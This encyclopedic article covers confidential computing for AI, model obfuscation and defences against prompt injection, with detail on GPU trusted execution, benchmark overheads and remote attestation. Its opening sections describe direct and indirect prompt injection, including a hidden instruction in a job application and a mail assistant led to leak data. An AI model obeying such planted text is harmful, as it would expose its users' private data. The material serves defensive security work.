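# Confidential computing, model obfuscation, prompt input validation and input segregation in AI systems

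## The four controls and the attackers they are meant to stop

Confidential computing keeps an AI model and the data people send to it secret from whoever runs the machine. Model obfuscation disguises a model so that someone who obtains it has trouble understanding or reusing it. Prompt input validation and input segregation try to stop hostile text from steering a model that reads it.

The four controls belong together mainly because OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, once grouped them in its AI Exchange, an open catalogue of threats to AI systems and countermeasures against them. The catalogue's August 2025 snapshot listed them under the heading "Adopt new IT security controls", apart from older measures that a security team could apply as they were or adapt. The grouping is loose because the controls protect different things from different attackers. A company that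 has installed one may have done nothing about the problems the other three address.

### Weights, prompts and data in use

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs, and running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a 16-gigabyte file. Anyone who has that file and knows the architecture (the order in which the calculation uses the weights) can run the model without the owner's consent and without paying for the training.

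Encryption protects a model's weights file on a disk (encryption at rest) and on its way across a network (encryption in transit). But a processor cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so to run the model, software must first decrypt both the weights and the user's request into memory. Security engineers call data in this state "data in use". According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a supplier's machine needs the input to a hosted model in clear text, so sensitive data "will exist unencrypted outside your infrastructure".

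Language models add a different kind of difficulty. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token should come next. The input text is called the prompt, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. In a working product, the prompt combines the company's standing instructions, the user's request, and other material the application adds because it might help, such as earlier messages, search results or an email.

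The model receives all of it as one sequence, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Databases used to have a similar weakness, which developers learned to close with parameterised queries, where a program sends the command and the user's values separately and the database never treats a value as a command. OWASP's *Input threats* points out that prompts have no equivalent. An application can put markers around the e-mail and label it as data, but the model processes the markers as tokens along with everything else, and it can still follow a sentence in the e-mail as an instruction.

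How much this matters depends on what the model's output can trigger. An agent is a system in which that output triggers actions without a person approving each one. The model writes structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a function that sends mail, with a recipient and a message. Ordinary software reads that text, calls the function and adds the result to the prompt for the next round of inference. OWASP describes degrees of agency, from a camera that opens a door to systems that plan and run in loops with no human involvement. Besides giving its user a bad answer, as a manipulated chatbot would, a manipulated agent may mail the customer list to a stranger before anyone notices.

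### One company and four attackers

A hypothetical company has trained its own language model for business correspondence. It runs the full model on rented cloud accelerators, the specialised chips that perform inference, and ships a smaller model inside a phone app so that the app works offline. It also sells an assistant that reads customers' incoming mail and replies on their behalf. Four kinds of attacker might target this company, and they differ mainly in what they can access.

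The operator of the machine, who controls the computer running the full model, may be an administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the provider's management software. According to the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, nearly all programs share a computer with a host system, and in the cloud somebody else runs that host. With ordinary hosting, whoever controls the host can read the memory of the programs on it, including the decrypted weights and the customers' decrypted mail. According to OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, stolen weights give a competitor the intellectual property and give an attacker a private copy to practise on without the live service's rate limits, access controls and detection.

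Anyone who installs the app already has the smaller model on their phone, and can search the phone's storage and attach analysis tools for as long as they like. Encrypting the model file gives only limited protection, because the app must decrypt the file to work, so the key must also reach the phone. The company mainly needs to protect the model's weights, since the user data on the phone mostly belongs to the person holding it.

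A customer who only sends queries cannot see the weights or memory but can still attempt two attacks. In model extraction, which OWASP calls model exfiltration, the customer collects a large number of questions and answers and trains an imitation on them. In direct prompt injection, the customer types instructions intended to override the company's own. This is usually called a jailbreak if the aim is to defeat the model's safety training. The damage from direct injection tends to stay in the customer's own session, because the person who wrote the prompt also receives the result, but it can spread when several users share a context or when the prompt sets off actions elsewhere.

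An attacker who writes a document that the model reads needs no account, no phone and no access to the data centre. In one of OWASP's examples, a job applicant hides white text on a white background, telling the model that screens applications to invite the applicant in any case. A stranger could attack the company's mail assistant in the same way by writing to one of the company's customers. The application pastes the message into the prompt, and the model may treat an instruction inside it like the customer's own request. This is indirect prompt injection, and OWASP likens it to remote code execution, the class of software flaw that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's computer.

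The mail assistant is close to a worst case here. OWASP adopts the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, which gives three conditions under which an agent can leak private data: an attacker can get text into the model's input, the model has access to sensitive information, and the system can send data out. An assistant that reads a full mailbox and answers strangers meets all three by design. The company could remove one, for instance by having the customer approve every reply, but that would make the product less useful.

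One person can also have several of these roles. A customer with both the app and an account could extract the small model from the phone, find inputs that make it misbehave, and then try them on the cloud model. According to OWASP, such inputs generally transfer more often when the two models are similar. A company that derives its phone model from its cloud model therefore has a reason to protect the phone model besides that model's own value.

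### What each control protects

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. The computation runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor whose memory the machine's own operator cannot read. This protects both the model's weights and user data, mainly from the cloud operator. OWASP's 2025 definition is narrower. It describes a development-time measure that hides training data and model parameters from the company's own model engineers, and it leaves out rented accelerators. The same document also recommends trusted execution environments for models in live operation, so OWASP differs more in terminology than in advice. Suppliers use the wider meaning, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists commercial products from AMD, Intel, IBM, ARM and Amazon, among others.

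Model obfuscation means storing or running a model in disguised form. It protects the model's weights and architecture from the owner of the device that holds them. OWASP claims only that obfuscation makes a model "more difficult" to extract and understand once an attacker has access to where it is stored. This limited claim seems right, because the device must still hold, in some form, everything it needs to compute correct answers.

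Prompt input validation inspects, cleans or rejects input before the model processes it. It protects the model's behaviour, and in principle it works against both a customer who types a hostile prompt and an outsider who sends one by email. OWASP devoted two sentences to it in 2025, one of them a caution that natural language is harder to check than a strict syntax such as that of database commands.

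Input segregation keeps untrusted content separate from instructions by marking the content, training the model to respect the marks, or designing the surrounding system to keep the two apart. It too protects the model's behaviour, but only against an attacker who writes a document the model reads. A customer's hostile prompt arrives where instructions belong, so segregation can't separate it from them, and OWASP says the control does not address direct prompt injection. OWASP's version marks untrusted content and tells the model to ignore commands inside the marks, but OWASP says most current models have no strict mechanism that guarantees they will ignore a given stretch of text.

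The four controls do little to stop one of the four attackers, the customer who copies the model through its answers. Confidential computing and obfuscation hide the weights, which this customer doesn't need. Prompt input validation and input segregation guard against manipulation, but the customer's questions may be ordinary. OWASP lists other measures for this threat, such as rate limits, access control, monitoring for suspicious series of inputs, and watermarks that may help to prove ownership afterwards. It says protection is "typically hard" if the attacker has access and the model allows intensive use.

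The secrecy controls also do not protect against hostile text. If the company moves its mail assistant into a trusted execution environment, the model still reads the stranger's e-mail there, along with the rest of the mail. A filter on incoming mail does not stop an administrator from copying the server's memory.

### How the grouping arose and what replaced it

Rob van der Veer, of the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the AI Exchange in 2022. By the August 2025 snapshot, OWASP had sorted the Exchange's technical security controls by how familiar they would be to an existing IT department. The department should apply conventional controls, such as access restrictions on stored models, and adapt a second group, made up of usage monitoring, model access control and rate limiting. The four controls made up the remaining group, which the department would have to adopt for the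 first time. Software obfuscation and protected processor memory, which underlie two of the four, existed well before anyone used them to guard language models, so only the asset they protected was new.

The 2026 version drops the heading and groups OWASP's controls by purpose: managing AI, building resilient models, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting data and behaviour. OWASP now lists confidential computing and model obfuscation alongside access control and output encoding, among the extended conventional controls for running systems. Confidential computing also remains in OWASP's *Development-time threats* as a way of "denying access to where sensitive data is processed".

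OWASP has renamed prompt input validation and expanded it into a control for handling prompt injection in both input and output. It now covers the responses that tools return to an agent, and OWASP advises checking a model's output if another model may later read it. Responsibility for the control moved from information security in 2025 to AI engineers in 2026. Input segregation remains a separate control under indirect prompt injection and is still classed as information security, though marking untrusted data is now also a step in the broader handling control.

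OWASP has also changed what it expects of the text controls, which matters more than the new filing. The 2026 version arranges defences against prompt injection in seven layers. The first is training and instructing the model to behave, and the second is handling input and output. The other five limit the damage from an attack that has got past both. They are human approval, automated checks on behaviour, and three increasingly tight ways of restricting an agent's permissions. OWASP says to assume that prompt injection can still succeed after the first two layers. By this standard, a company that relies only on validation and segregation to protect its mail assistant has left out most of the defence.

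*Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), published by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, divides the controls in a similar way. It groups trusted execution environments, runtime obfuscation and encryption at rest as extra layers of protection for model parameters, on top of ordinary access control. It covers prompt validation and segregation under the handling of model input and output. The guidelines are firmer than OWASP about input segregation, calling it "critical" wherever a prompt has several sources. They recommend separating user-provided input from system-generated context, while OWASP separates untrusted data from trusted instructions. OWASP's distinction suits the mail assistant better because the dangerous text comes from a stranger but is fetched by the system. A developer who took the SANS wording literally might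 therefore treat the stranger's e-mail as trusted.

Two formal standards, ISO/IEC 27090 on AI security and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for the European Union's AI Act, cover the same topics. OWASP says that it contributed 70 pages to each, and that its summary of essential threats and controls aligns completely with both and with the SANS guidelines. But some of the same people worked on all of these documents. Van der Veer leads the AI Exchange, co-wrote the SANS guidelines, and has worked on both ISO/IEC 27090 and the standards for the AI Act. The agreement among the documents is useful for compliance, but it is weak evidence of how well any of the controls holds up under attack.

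## How protected hardware isolates an AI workload

The hypothetical company rents the accelerators behind its mail assistant, so the cloud provider owns and manages the server and can send a technician to open it. The model can compute only on unencrypted data, or plaintext. Confidential hardware therefore confines the plaintext to a few places that the provider's software cannot reach, and encrypts it when it moves between them.

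NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a lack of trust among three parties. The company fears that the provider will copy its weights, the provider cannot be sure that the company's software is harmless, and the customer may not want either of them to see the mail. Protected hardware addresses the company's fear of the provider much more than the customer's distrust of the company.

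### Isolation on the processor

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the hardware among them. On an ordinary server, it can also read all their memory. Processor makers have built trusted execution environments of two sizes to prevent this.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program, called an enclave. Even the operating system is outside the enclave, so there is little code to trust. But a developer has to split the program into parts that run inside and outside the enclave, or wrap it in special libraries, which is awkward for an inference server with drivers and many gigabytes of weights.

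Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The company can move its existing software into such a confidential virtual machine largely unchanged. The confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator works only alongside a processor technology such as TDX or SEV, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which examined the mode as far as its closed software allowed.

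Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt data coming back. The hypervisor never has this key, so an administrator who copies the contents of the memory chips gets ciphertext. Data inside the processor is plaintext. Hardware isolation protects the registers and caches that hold it, according to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*.

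A hypervisor could tamper with encrypted memory without being able to read it, by moving blocks around or putting an old copy back. AMD added Secure Nested Paging to counter this, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends it over plain SEV for that reason. Intel built comparable checks into TDX. These protections are more convincing against a hostile hypervisor than against someone who has attached equipment to the memory bus.

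### One prompt from arrival to reply

Before any customer connects, the confidential virtual machine and the accelerator need a shared secret. The driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the accelerator, performs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with the accelerator's firmware. This exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They then use the secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Once remote attestation has confirmed which hardware and software are running, the company's key server releases the key that decrypts the model's weights. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator by the same route that prompts will take later.

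When a customer asks the assistant to answer an e-mail, the customer's app encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Only the app and the software inside the confidential virtual machine should hold the session keys, but whether they do depends on how the company has set up its service. Many cloud services decrypt TLS traffic at a gateway in front of the server, and if the cloud provider ran that gateway, the provider could read the e-mail before it reached the protected hardware.

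The network card lies outside the trusted area, so it cannot write into the virtual machine's private memory. Instead, it puts the encrypted request in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. Software in the virtual machine copies the request into private memory and decrypts it with the TLS key. The programs that handle the request inside the virtual machine then work with plaintext, although the memory chips still hold it encrypted under the processor's key. The software adds the company's standing instructions and the e-mail to the request, and splits the whole prompt into tokens.

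The driver encrypts the tokens again, this time with a key it shares with the accelerator, and places them in another staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The accelerator fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it with its copy of the key and writes the plaintext into a protected region of its own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two safeguards for this transfer. The sender attaches a tag to every message and the receiver recalculates it, so an altered message fails the check. Both sides also count the messages and mix the count into the encryption, so a recorded message fails to decrypt if someone sends it again. The host can read the staging buffer at any point, but the buffer contains only ciphertext.

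The accelerator then computes on the prompt and weights in plaintext. It normally encrypts each new token as it is generated and sends it through the staging buffer to the virtual machine, where the software decrypts it, turns it into text and encrypts the reply for the customer under TLS. A reply of 500 tokens can require about 500 such transfers, which account for much of the performance overhead.

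The provider has held none of the keys, but the company's software has had access to all the data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that a phone passes to a server. Apple is extending the service to Google's cloud with NVIDIA's confidential mode, and NVIDIA claimed in its announcement that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Isolation alone cannot support that claim, because a program inside the virtual machine could log every prompt or send it elsewhere. Users also need a way to check which program is running.

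### The accelerator's memory and links

NVIDIA introduced the confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it with Blackwell, which includes the B200. The protection varies from one part of the machine to another:

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's main memory | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| Staging buffer and link to the accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
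| Accelerator's memory | Access control only | Access control; accounts of encryption conflict |
| NVLink, between accelerators | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

The accelerator's memory sits in the same package as the compute chip. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA does not encrypt this memory on the H100 and relies on a hardware firewall instead. The firewall blocks direct reads and writes from outside to a protected region that can take up about 90% of the memory, and only a small subset of the control registers is visible to the host. The accelerator also wipes its memory before another virtual machine can use it. To bypass these protections, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes as impractical.

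Sources differ on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data in their memory. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the data as encrypted, but they measured speed and explicitly did not audit security. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, describe the GPU as decrypting data on arrival, and mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories" only in passing. Unless NVIDIA clarifies this, a buyer should probably assume that only access control protects Blackwell's memory.

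A large model may need several accelerators, which exchange partial results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper accelerators send this traffic unencrypted, so anyone able to tap the links could read it. NVIDIA restricts Hopper's multi-accelerator mode to machines with eight accelerators and assigns all eight to one virtual machine, so no other tenant shares the links. Blackwell accelerators encrypt NVLink traffic. For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a protected area that spans a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors.

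The staging buffer is a workaround for processors that cannot admit an outside device into their trusted area. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, lets a confidential virtual machine admit the accelerator, which can then read private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. This should be faster because it avoids the buffer. However, the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support the standard, and Khan, Asad and Grunseid write that this support was not yet shipping for the machine they tested.

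### Confidential bare metal

NVIDIA offers its confidential mode in three forms: confidential virtual machines, confidential containers and Confidential Bare Metal. Confidential containers are for companies that manage their programs with the cluster software Kubernetes, and they wrap each group of programs in its own small protected virtual machine. Confidential Bare Metal, the newest form, gives the model's owner a whole dedicated server. A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), dates the launch to 21 October 2026 and describes the product as a way for developers of frontier models to use other companies' servers while managing the software themselves.

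NVIDIA states that the model's owner operates and verifies this environment, and that the infrastructure provider stays "outside the trusted boundary". It does not explain on its product page what performs the functions of the confidential virtual machine. A dedicated server without the provider's hypervisor removes one obvious means of access, but the provider still has physical access. It may also have access through the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to service the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that such a controller can ordinarily give access to everything in the server, and that Hopper and Blackwell accelerators block its routes to tenant data. A buyer would have to ask NVIDIA whether the bare-metal mode protects the processor's memory as well as TDX or SEV-SNP does.

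Much of the adoption is still only planned. The AI developer Cohere plans to build the mode into its Model Vault service, according to 界面新闻. The cloud company CoreWeave announced in October 2026 that it "intends" to offer NVIDIA's confidential computing across processors, accelerators and NVLink, starting with selected bare-metal systems. The new mode would change little for the mail assistant's customers, because the company that runs the software could still read their mail.

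### What the protection costs

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, protected inference on Blackwell runs at up to 98% of normal speed. This is a vendor's best case, and two other measurements were lower.

Khan, Asad and Grunseid published the more detailed study in August 2026. They ran each workload on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 accelerators, first with TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode on and then with both off, using the same disks and accelerators. Their employer, Confidential AI, sells confidential computing services and so has an interest in reporting low performance losses. But they published unflattering results alongside the good ones and traced most of the losses to a cause.

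*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) provides a check from outside both companies. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, ran the tests on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. The table instead shows the loss as a share of normal speed, which is 15.0% and 17.5%.

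| Model and hardware | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one B200 | Standard inference software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | Patched software, ten combinations of prompt and reply length | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | Patched, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
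| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, one H100 | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

The slowdown ranges from 1.2% to 39% because workloads differ in how much encrypted traffic they generate for each unit of computation. The accelerator does arithmetic almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it. The delay comes from the encrypted traffic between the processor and the accelerator, and between accelerators. If encryption added 1 millisecond to each step in which the model produces a token, for example, a 20-millisecond step would take 5% longer and a 2-millisecond step would take 50% longer.

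Khan, Asad and Grunseid measured a real case near the bad end of that range. A processor directs an accelerator by submitting small units of work called kernels. One submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. The inference program vLLM made about 185 submissions for every step of a nine-billion-parameter model, so the extra 12 microseconds per submission added 2.28 milliseconds to a step of 4.51 milliseconds, an increase of about 50%.

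Software can remove most of this delay by recording a whole step in advance and submitting the recording as one unit. In a synthetic test with about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor submitted the kernels one by one, but 1.04 times as long when it submitted a single recording. Serving more customers at once also reduces the relative slowdown, because each step contains more computation while the added delay stays the same.

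The losses of 34 to 39% in the table occur because the accelerator sits idle while finished tokens are copied back to the processor. The inference program SGLang normally copies each token while the accelerator works on the next one, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. Patches to SGLang move the copying to a separate worker so that the rest of the program can keep running.

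The paper credits these patches with reducing the loss to under 1%, but its two tables compare an unpatched model of 8 billion parameters with a patched one of 72 billion. The larger model takes longer per step, so a fixed delay would slow it by a smaller percentage even without the patches. Another measurement in the paper is better evidence, because it shows the patches cutting the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is about the normal speed. The patches probably account for most of the improvement, and a company that installs standard software without them could still lose a third of its capacity.

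Patches cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. The accelerators exchange a burst of data when processing a prompt and comparatively little for each token they generate afterwards, so a longer reply spreads the delay from the burst over more tokens. MiniMax-M2.7 therefore lost 14.4% of its performance with replies of 256 tokens and about 3% with replies of 2,048. A mail assistant that reads long threads and writes short answers is near the high end of this range.

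The performance loss in confidential mode also depends on how engineers divide the model among accelerators. When they split the attention calculation (the part that relates tokens to one another) between accelerators, the loss on MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-397B ran without that split, and its loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The overhead is harder to reduce in training, where accelerators constantly exchange data. Khan, Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13%, though a run with eight-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic but not the exchange, took 24% longer in confidential mode.

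Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so it is unclear how much of their 15 to 17.5% came from the H100 and how much from the software. The average wait for the first token also rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Those figures need care because the test sent Mistral ten requests a second, while the same set-up completed only about 1.5 a second in another of their experiments. If the requests were similar, most of the wait in the test was spent in a queue. The effect on capacity is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection on, compared with about 40 without it.

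Khan, Asad and Grunseid recorded transfers to the accelerator at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, depending on the test, against 51.6 normally. At those speeds, the company's 16-gigabyte weights file would take roughly two to five seconds to load instead of a third of a second, which matters only when a server starts or switches models. They found no increase in power use, and the mode reserved a fixed 700 megabytes of accelerator memory. Confidential mode also switches off the detailed timers and profilers that engineers use to tune software, because these could leak information, so a slow configuration is harder to diagnose.

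Neither study covers models spread over several servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and a network card, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends, and the low single-digit losses may not carry over. For a service on one machine, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first. That is a sounder starting point than NVIDIA's 2%, at least until the company running the service has tested its own traffic on patched software.

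### Computing without trusted hardware

Two kinds of cryptography can hide data during computation without relying on a chip maker's isolation. With homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts the prompt and the server computes directly on the ciphertext without holding the key. With secure multiparty computation, several servers each receive a random-looking share of the data and exchange messages to work out the answer, and the data stays secret unless too many of them collude. Both methods require far more work than ordinary computation. Homomorphic encryption turns each simple operation into arithmetic on very large objects and is poorly suited to the non-linear functions in a language model, while multiparty computation sends large amounts of data between the servers. Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that a three-server protocol took about five minutes to produce one token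 from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B. Khan, Asad and Grunseid measured 8.28 milliseconds per token for the similar-sized Qwen3-8B in confidential mode, even without the patches. The hardware differs and the *PUMA* figure is three years old, but later protocols would need to be about 36,000 times faster to match the speed measured in confidential mode. A company that wants its assistant to answer while the customer waits has to trust the chip maker, and it needs evidence that the provider's machine is really the one the chip maker designed.

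## How remote attestation decides who receives the keys

The cloud provider has only an encrypted file of the model's weights until the company's key server releases the key. Any software that receives the key can read the model. The provider controls the machine and the network in front of it, so the key server cannot rely on a machine identifying itself as protected. Remote attestation gives the key server a report of which hardware and software are running, signed with a key that originates in the chip.

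### Measuring the software

A confidential virtual machine starts in stages. Firmware loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel loads the inference program. Each stage calculates a cryptographic hash of the next one before handing over control. The hash is a short number computed from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated number.

The processor combines these hashes in a measurement register. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only extend the register by this rule:

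new value = hash(old value joined with the component's hash)

As a simplified example, suppose each component's hash is a two-digit number, and each update triples the old value, adds the component's number and keeps the last two digits.

| Stage | Approved software | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware (31) | 31 | 31 |
| Kernel (52, or 53 if altered) | 45 | 46 |
| Inference program (18) | 53 | 56 |

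The inference program is the same in both columns, but the final value differs because the kernel changed. The order matters too, since loading the kernel before the firmware would give 79. With the toy rule, an attacker could hide the altered kernel by swapping in an inference program numbered 15, which would return the final value to 53. With a real cryptographic hash, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement. An altered kernel could misreport the programs it loads, but it cannot undo the firmware's earlier measurement of the kernel itself.

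In Intel's TDX, the attestation report has separate fields for Intel's own isolation software (the TDX module), the virtual machine's firmware, and what loads later. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Greek security company CENSUS, tested whether an outsider can predict these values. CENSUS built a system image from Ubuntu Linux, ran it on Google Cloud, and compared the expected measurements with the reported ones. The register covering the image matched exactly, and a Google tool reproduced the firmware's value. CENSUS did not precompute one other register, whose contents vary with events during start-up. A verifier can therefore predict much of the report, though it takes work.

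### Signing the report and releasing the key

Intel fuses secret keys into each processor at the factory. The processor uses one of them to derive an attestation key, and Intel certifies that key through a chain of certificates ending in Intel's root certificate. Anyone who has the root certificate can check that a report came from a genuine Intel processor. The company's key server would use such a report as follows:

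1. The key server sends the virtual machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the random number and puts the result in a 64-byte field that TDX reserves for the virtual machine's own data.
3. The processor produces a local report containing the measurements and this field. A small Intel program outside the virtual machine, the quoting enclave, signs it with the attestation key.
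4. The key server checks the signature and the certificates, including whether Intel has revoked any of them. It compares the measurements with its list of approved values, checks the random number and public key, and rejects machines that are in debug mode or lack required security updates.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weight-decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The provider carries this message but cannot read it, because only the virtual machine has the private key.

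The random number stops the provider from replaying a report that it recorded before tampering with the machine. Including the public key stops the provider from forwarding a genuine report from a protected machine and then collecting the decryption key on an ordinary one.

The company also has to decide where to keep the key between restarts. CENSUS compares an outside key server with a key that the virtual machine generates and locks to its own measured state. The self-generated key works without a network connection, but nobody outside can withdraw it later. An outside server can refuse the next request, but if the server fails, the service cannot start. For valuable weights, the outside server seems the better choice because the company can stop approving a version once someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, a provider could start the old version again and receive the key.

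Customers can use the same procedure to protect the data they send. Before the company's app sends an e-mail to the assistant, it requests a fresh report from the server. The report includes a hash of the certificate that the server uses for its encrypted connection, and the app sends the e-mail only over a connection with that certificate. A gateway belonging to the cloud provider could pass the report along, but it could not decrypt the e-mail because it would not have the private key.

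Intel also offers a service, Trust Authority, that checks attestation reports and returns a signed verdict. Customers who use it don't have to examine certificates themselves, but they have to trust the service as well as the chip. CENSUS advises customers to compare the verdict with the original report. During its tests, CENSUS also found and reported a non-malicious bug in the service.

### Binding the accelerator's report to the processor's

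The processor's report does not cover the accelerator, where the weights and prompts are in plaintext during inference. NVIDIA therefore fuses a key into each accelerator so that the accelerator can sign its own report. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the accelerator runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. In confidential mode, it accepts the user's programs only after attestation has succeeded.

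Even when both reports are valid, the verifier needs evidence that the virtual machine it has checked is using the accelerator it has checked. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could present genuine reports from a confidential virtual machine and an H100 in a different rack, while the virtual machine sends the weights to a third device whose protection is switched off.

Intel's Trust Authority was supposed to check both reports together, but this failed on the early-access Google Cloud machines that CENSUS tested in April 2025. CENSUS linked the reports by hand instead. Its client sent a random number to the virtual machine, which created a certificate containing the number and put the certificate's hash into the TDX report. After checking that report, the client opened an encrypted connection and checked that the other end used the same certificate. Software in the virtual machine then confirmed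 that the accelerator's confidential mode was on and was not the development version. It obtained a report from the accelerator and returned a token from NVIDIA's attestation service. The client checked the token before uploading its workload over the same connection.

This works, but it makes the accelerator's report depend on the processor's. The virtual machine, not the client, chose the random number for the accelerator, so the client relied on the virtual machine's software to request the report from the right device. The company's key server could accept that if the processor's report had identified exactly which software made the request.

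CENSUS found that security also depends on the driver, which negotiates the encryption keys with the accelerator. The accelerator's report covers the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself. A tampered driver could therefore undermine the key exchange while the accelerator still returned a valid report. CENSUS recommends checking the driver on the processor's side, for example by measuring the whole disk image. A key server that approved only the kernel and the accelerator's firmware would leave the driver unchecked.

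### The limits of a valid report

A measurement identifies software without showing what it does. An approved program that logs every prompt or contains an unintentional mistake still produces a valid report. Measurements also record software as it loads, so an attacker who exploits a bug later can take control without changing the measurements.

A valid attestation report doesn't require anyone to publish the source code. If a company does publish it, customers still need to know that the measured program came from that source. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore the same hash.

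CENSUS found that the components of a single machine varied widely in openness. Intel publishes source and build instructions for the quoting enclave, and CENSUS compiled a copy whose hash matched Intel's. Intel offered no equivalent method for the TDX module, so CENSUS could not reproduce its measurement the same way. Google provided a signed copy of the virtual machine's firmware and a way to check its measurement, but no source. A customer could confirm that the machine was running Google's firmware but could not easily find out what the firmware did.

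According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so it could alter a report and re-sign it, and the report would still pass the certificate checks. CENSUS calls this unlikely, and a company relying on attestation already has to trust Intel to isolate the memory. Outsiders have forged attestation by breaking the hardware's protections.

### Publishing the approved software

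The key server can use a private list of approved measurements because the company is protecting its own weights. The customer is less protected, because if the company both writes the software and chooses which measurements the app accepts, it could approve a version that stores e-mails, and the app would report no problem.

A transparency log makes such a change visible. It is a public list of software releases that the operator can add to but cannot edit without detection. Each entry contributes to a single hash of the whole list, much as each component contributes to the measurement register. An observer who has saved an old hash can check that the current log still contains every earlier entry. If the app accepts only measurements in the log, the company cannot run a special version for one customer without leaving a public record.

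A release that appears in the log can still be unsafe, so somebody has to examine the software. For that, the company must publish the binary (the compiled program that runs on the server) as well as its hash. With only the hash, an outsider can see that something has changed but cannot tell what. Observers also need to compare their copies of the log, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of it to different people.

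### Deployed systems

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device chooses servers whose measurements match a release in the public log, then encrypts its request so that only those servers can open it. Apple removed remote shells and general-purpose logging from these servers, which reduces the harm that approved software can do. Apple also promises to publish the binary of every production release, but only part of the source code.

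Apple has up to 90 days after adding a release to the log to publish its binary, or less if an update supersedes it sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Once they have the binary, they can start it on a Mac in Apple's research environment, which Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes as a way to debug the software and check the log's consistency.

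An attestation report shows that a chip is genuine, but not which building it is in or who has opened its case. Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers reach the data centre. Apple also commissions independent audits every quarter of how it prepares and verifies the servers, and the latest covers the year to 30 April 2026. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

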